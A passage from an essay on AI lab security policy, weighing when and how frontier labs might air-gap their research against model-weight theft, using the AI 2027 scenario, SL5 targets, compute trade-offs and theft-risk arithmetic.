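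In *AI 2027*, the government first puts security staff into the leading company. A defence contract then requires everyone who works on its models to have a security clearance within two months. Some foreign staff and people with suspect political views lose their roles, but so much of the research is automated by then that the loss is "only somewhat costly". A spy still gets through, and is exposed by August, after the government has ordered the company to restrict its internet connections further and has wiretapped its employees. Only some of the earlier measures apply to the company's American rivals.

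A government that isolates a lab can also compensate it with more computing power. Officials in the scenario consider seizing other American companies' datacentres, which would raise the leader's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as in Forethought's formula with ρ = 0, this would make the lab about 1.58 times as fast, more than offsetting a slowdown factor of 1.44. Priority access to new chips or electricity would be less extreme and could have the same effect on a smaller scale.

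American rules would not bind foreign labs, but those labs may have their own reasons to isolate. In *AI 2027*, China air-gaps its main AI datacentre because it fears American sabotage. When the United States launches cyberattacks in retaliation for China's theft of an American AI model, the attacks do little immediate damage. If both countries isolate, neither falls behind the other as a result, and each loses less to the other's spies and hackers.

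### Preparing early

A lab can prepare the buildings, equipment and procedures for isolation but stay connected until the danger justifies isolating. If isolation slows its research by a factor of 1.44, each year that it safely delays isolating saves 3.7 months of lead. The SL5 draft's target of a six-month switch to isolation would give labs this option. The target in the SL5 Task Force's public statement of purpose is more ambitious, at three to six months.

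An unprepared lab would need much longer. In Dean's scenario, going from level 3 to level 5 security for weights takes about a year, even with a top-priority government effort. Most of the security professionals Dean polled thought level 5 would take more than six months and a lot of government help. The leading labs would also be starting from a lower level. The AI Futures Project thinks Anthropic and OpenAI did not deserve a level 3 rating in 2026, because they were not yet secure against current AI agents.

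The longer a lab takes to switch to isolation, the more time thieves have to strike first. At a 4% monthly chance of theft, the risk is about 12% over three months, 22% over six and 39% over twelve. A lab that decides to isolate after noticing a serious attempt may face a much higher monthly risk.

Some of the work has to start before a lab decides whether to isolate. Thiergart and colleagues focus on the items with the longest lead times, such as building secure facilities and buying hardware. New security features in AI chips take years to develop, so labs have to discuss them with manufacturers while the chips are still being designed. IFP, an American think tank, groups the necessary work into hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations, and argues that each recommended step would improve security even if nobody took the others. A lab that prepared but never isolated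 would therefore still gain some security.

Trials would also replace some of the guesses about how much isolation would cost and how much it would slow research. IAPS proposes that government agencies and industry run a small secure facility for using trained models, to find out how feasible and expensive advanced security is. A similar trial with research agents would be more useful to a lab deciding whether to isolate. The lab could move one research team and its agents behind an air gap for three months, compare their cycle times with those of a connected team, and find out which approvals caused the longest waits.

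Choosing when to isolate may be the hardest part. In *AI 2027*, the president adds security requirements to the leading company's contract shortly before the theft, too late to prevent it. A company that decided to isolate in June 2027, when AI was speeding up its algorithmic research tenfold, would make as much algorithmic progress in the six months before the air gap was ready as would once have taken about five years. To protect the models that automate research, a lab would have to decide while people still did much of the work, when isolation slows them most and the need for it is hardest to prove.
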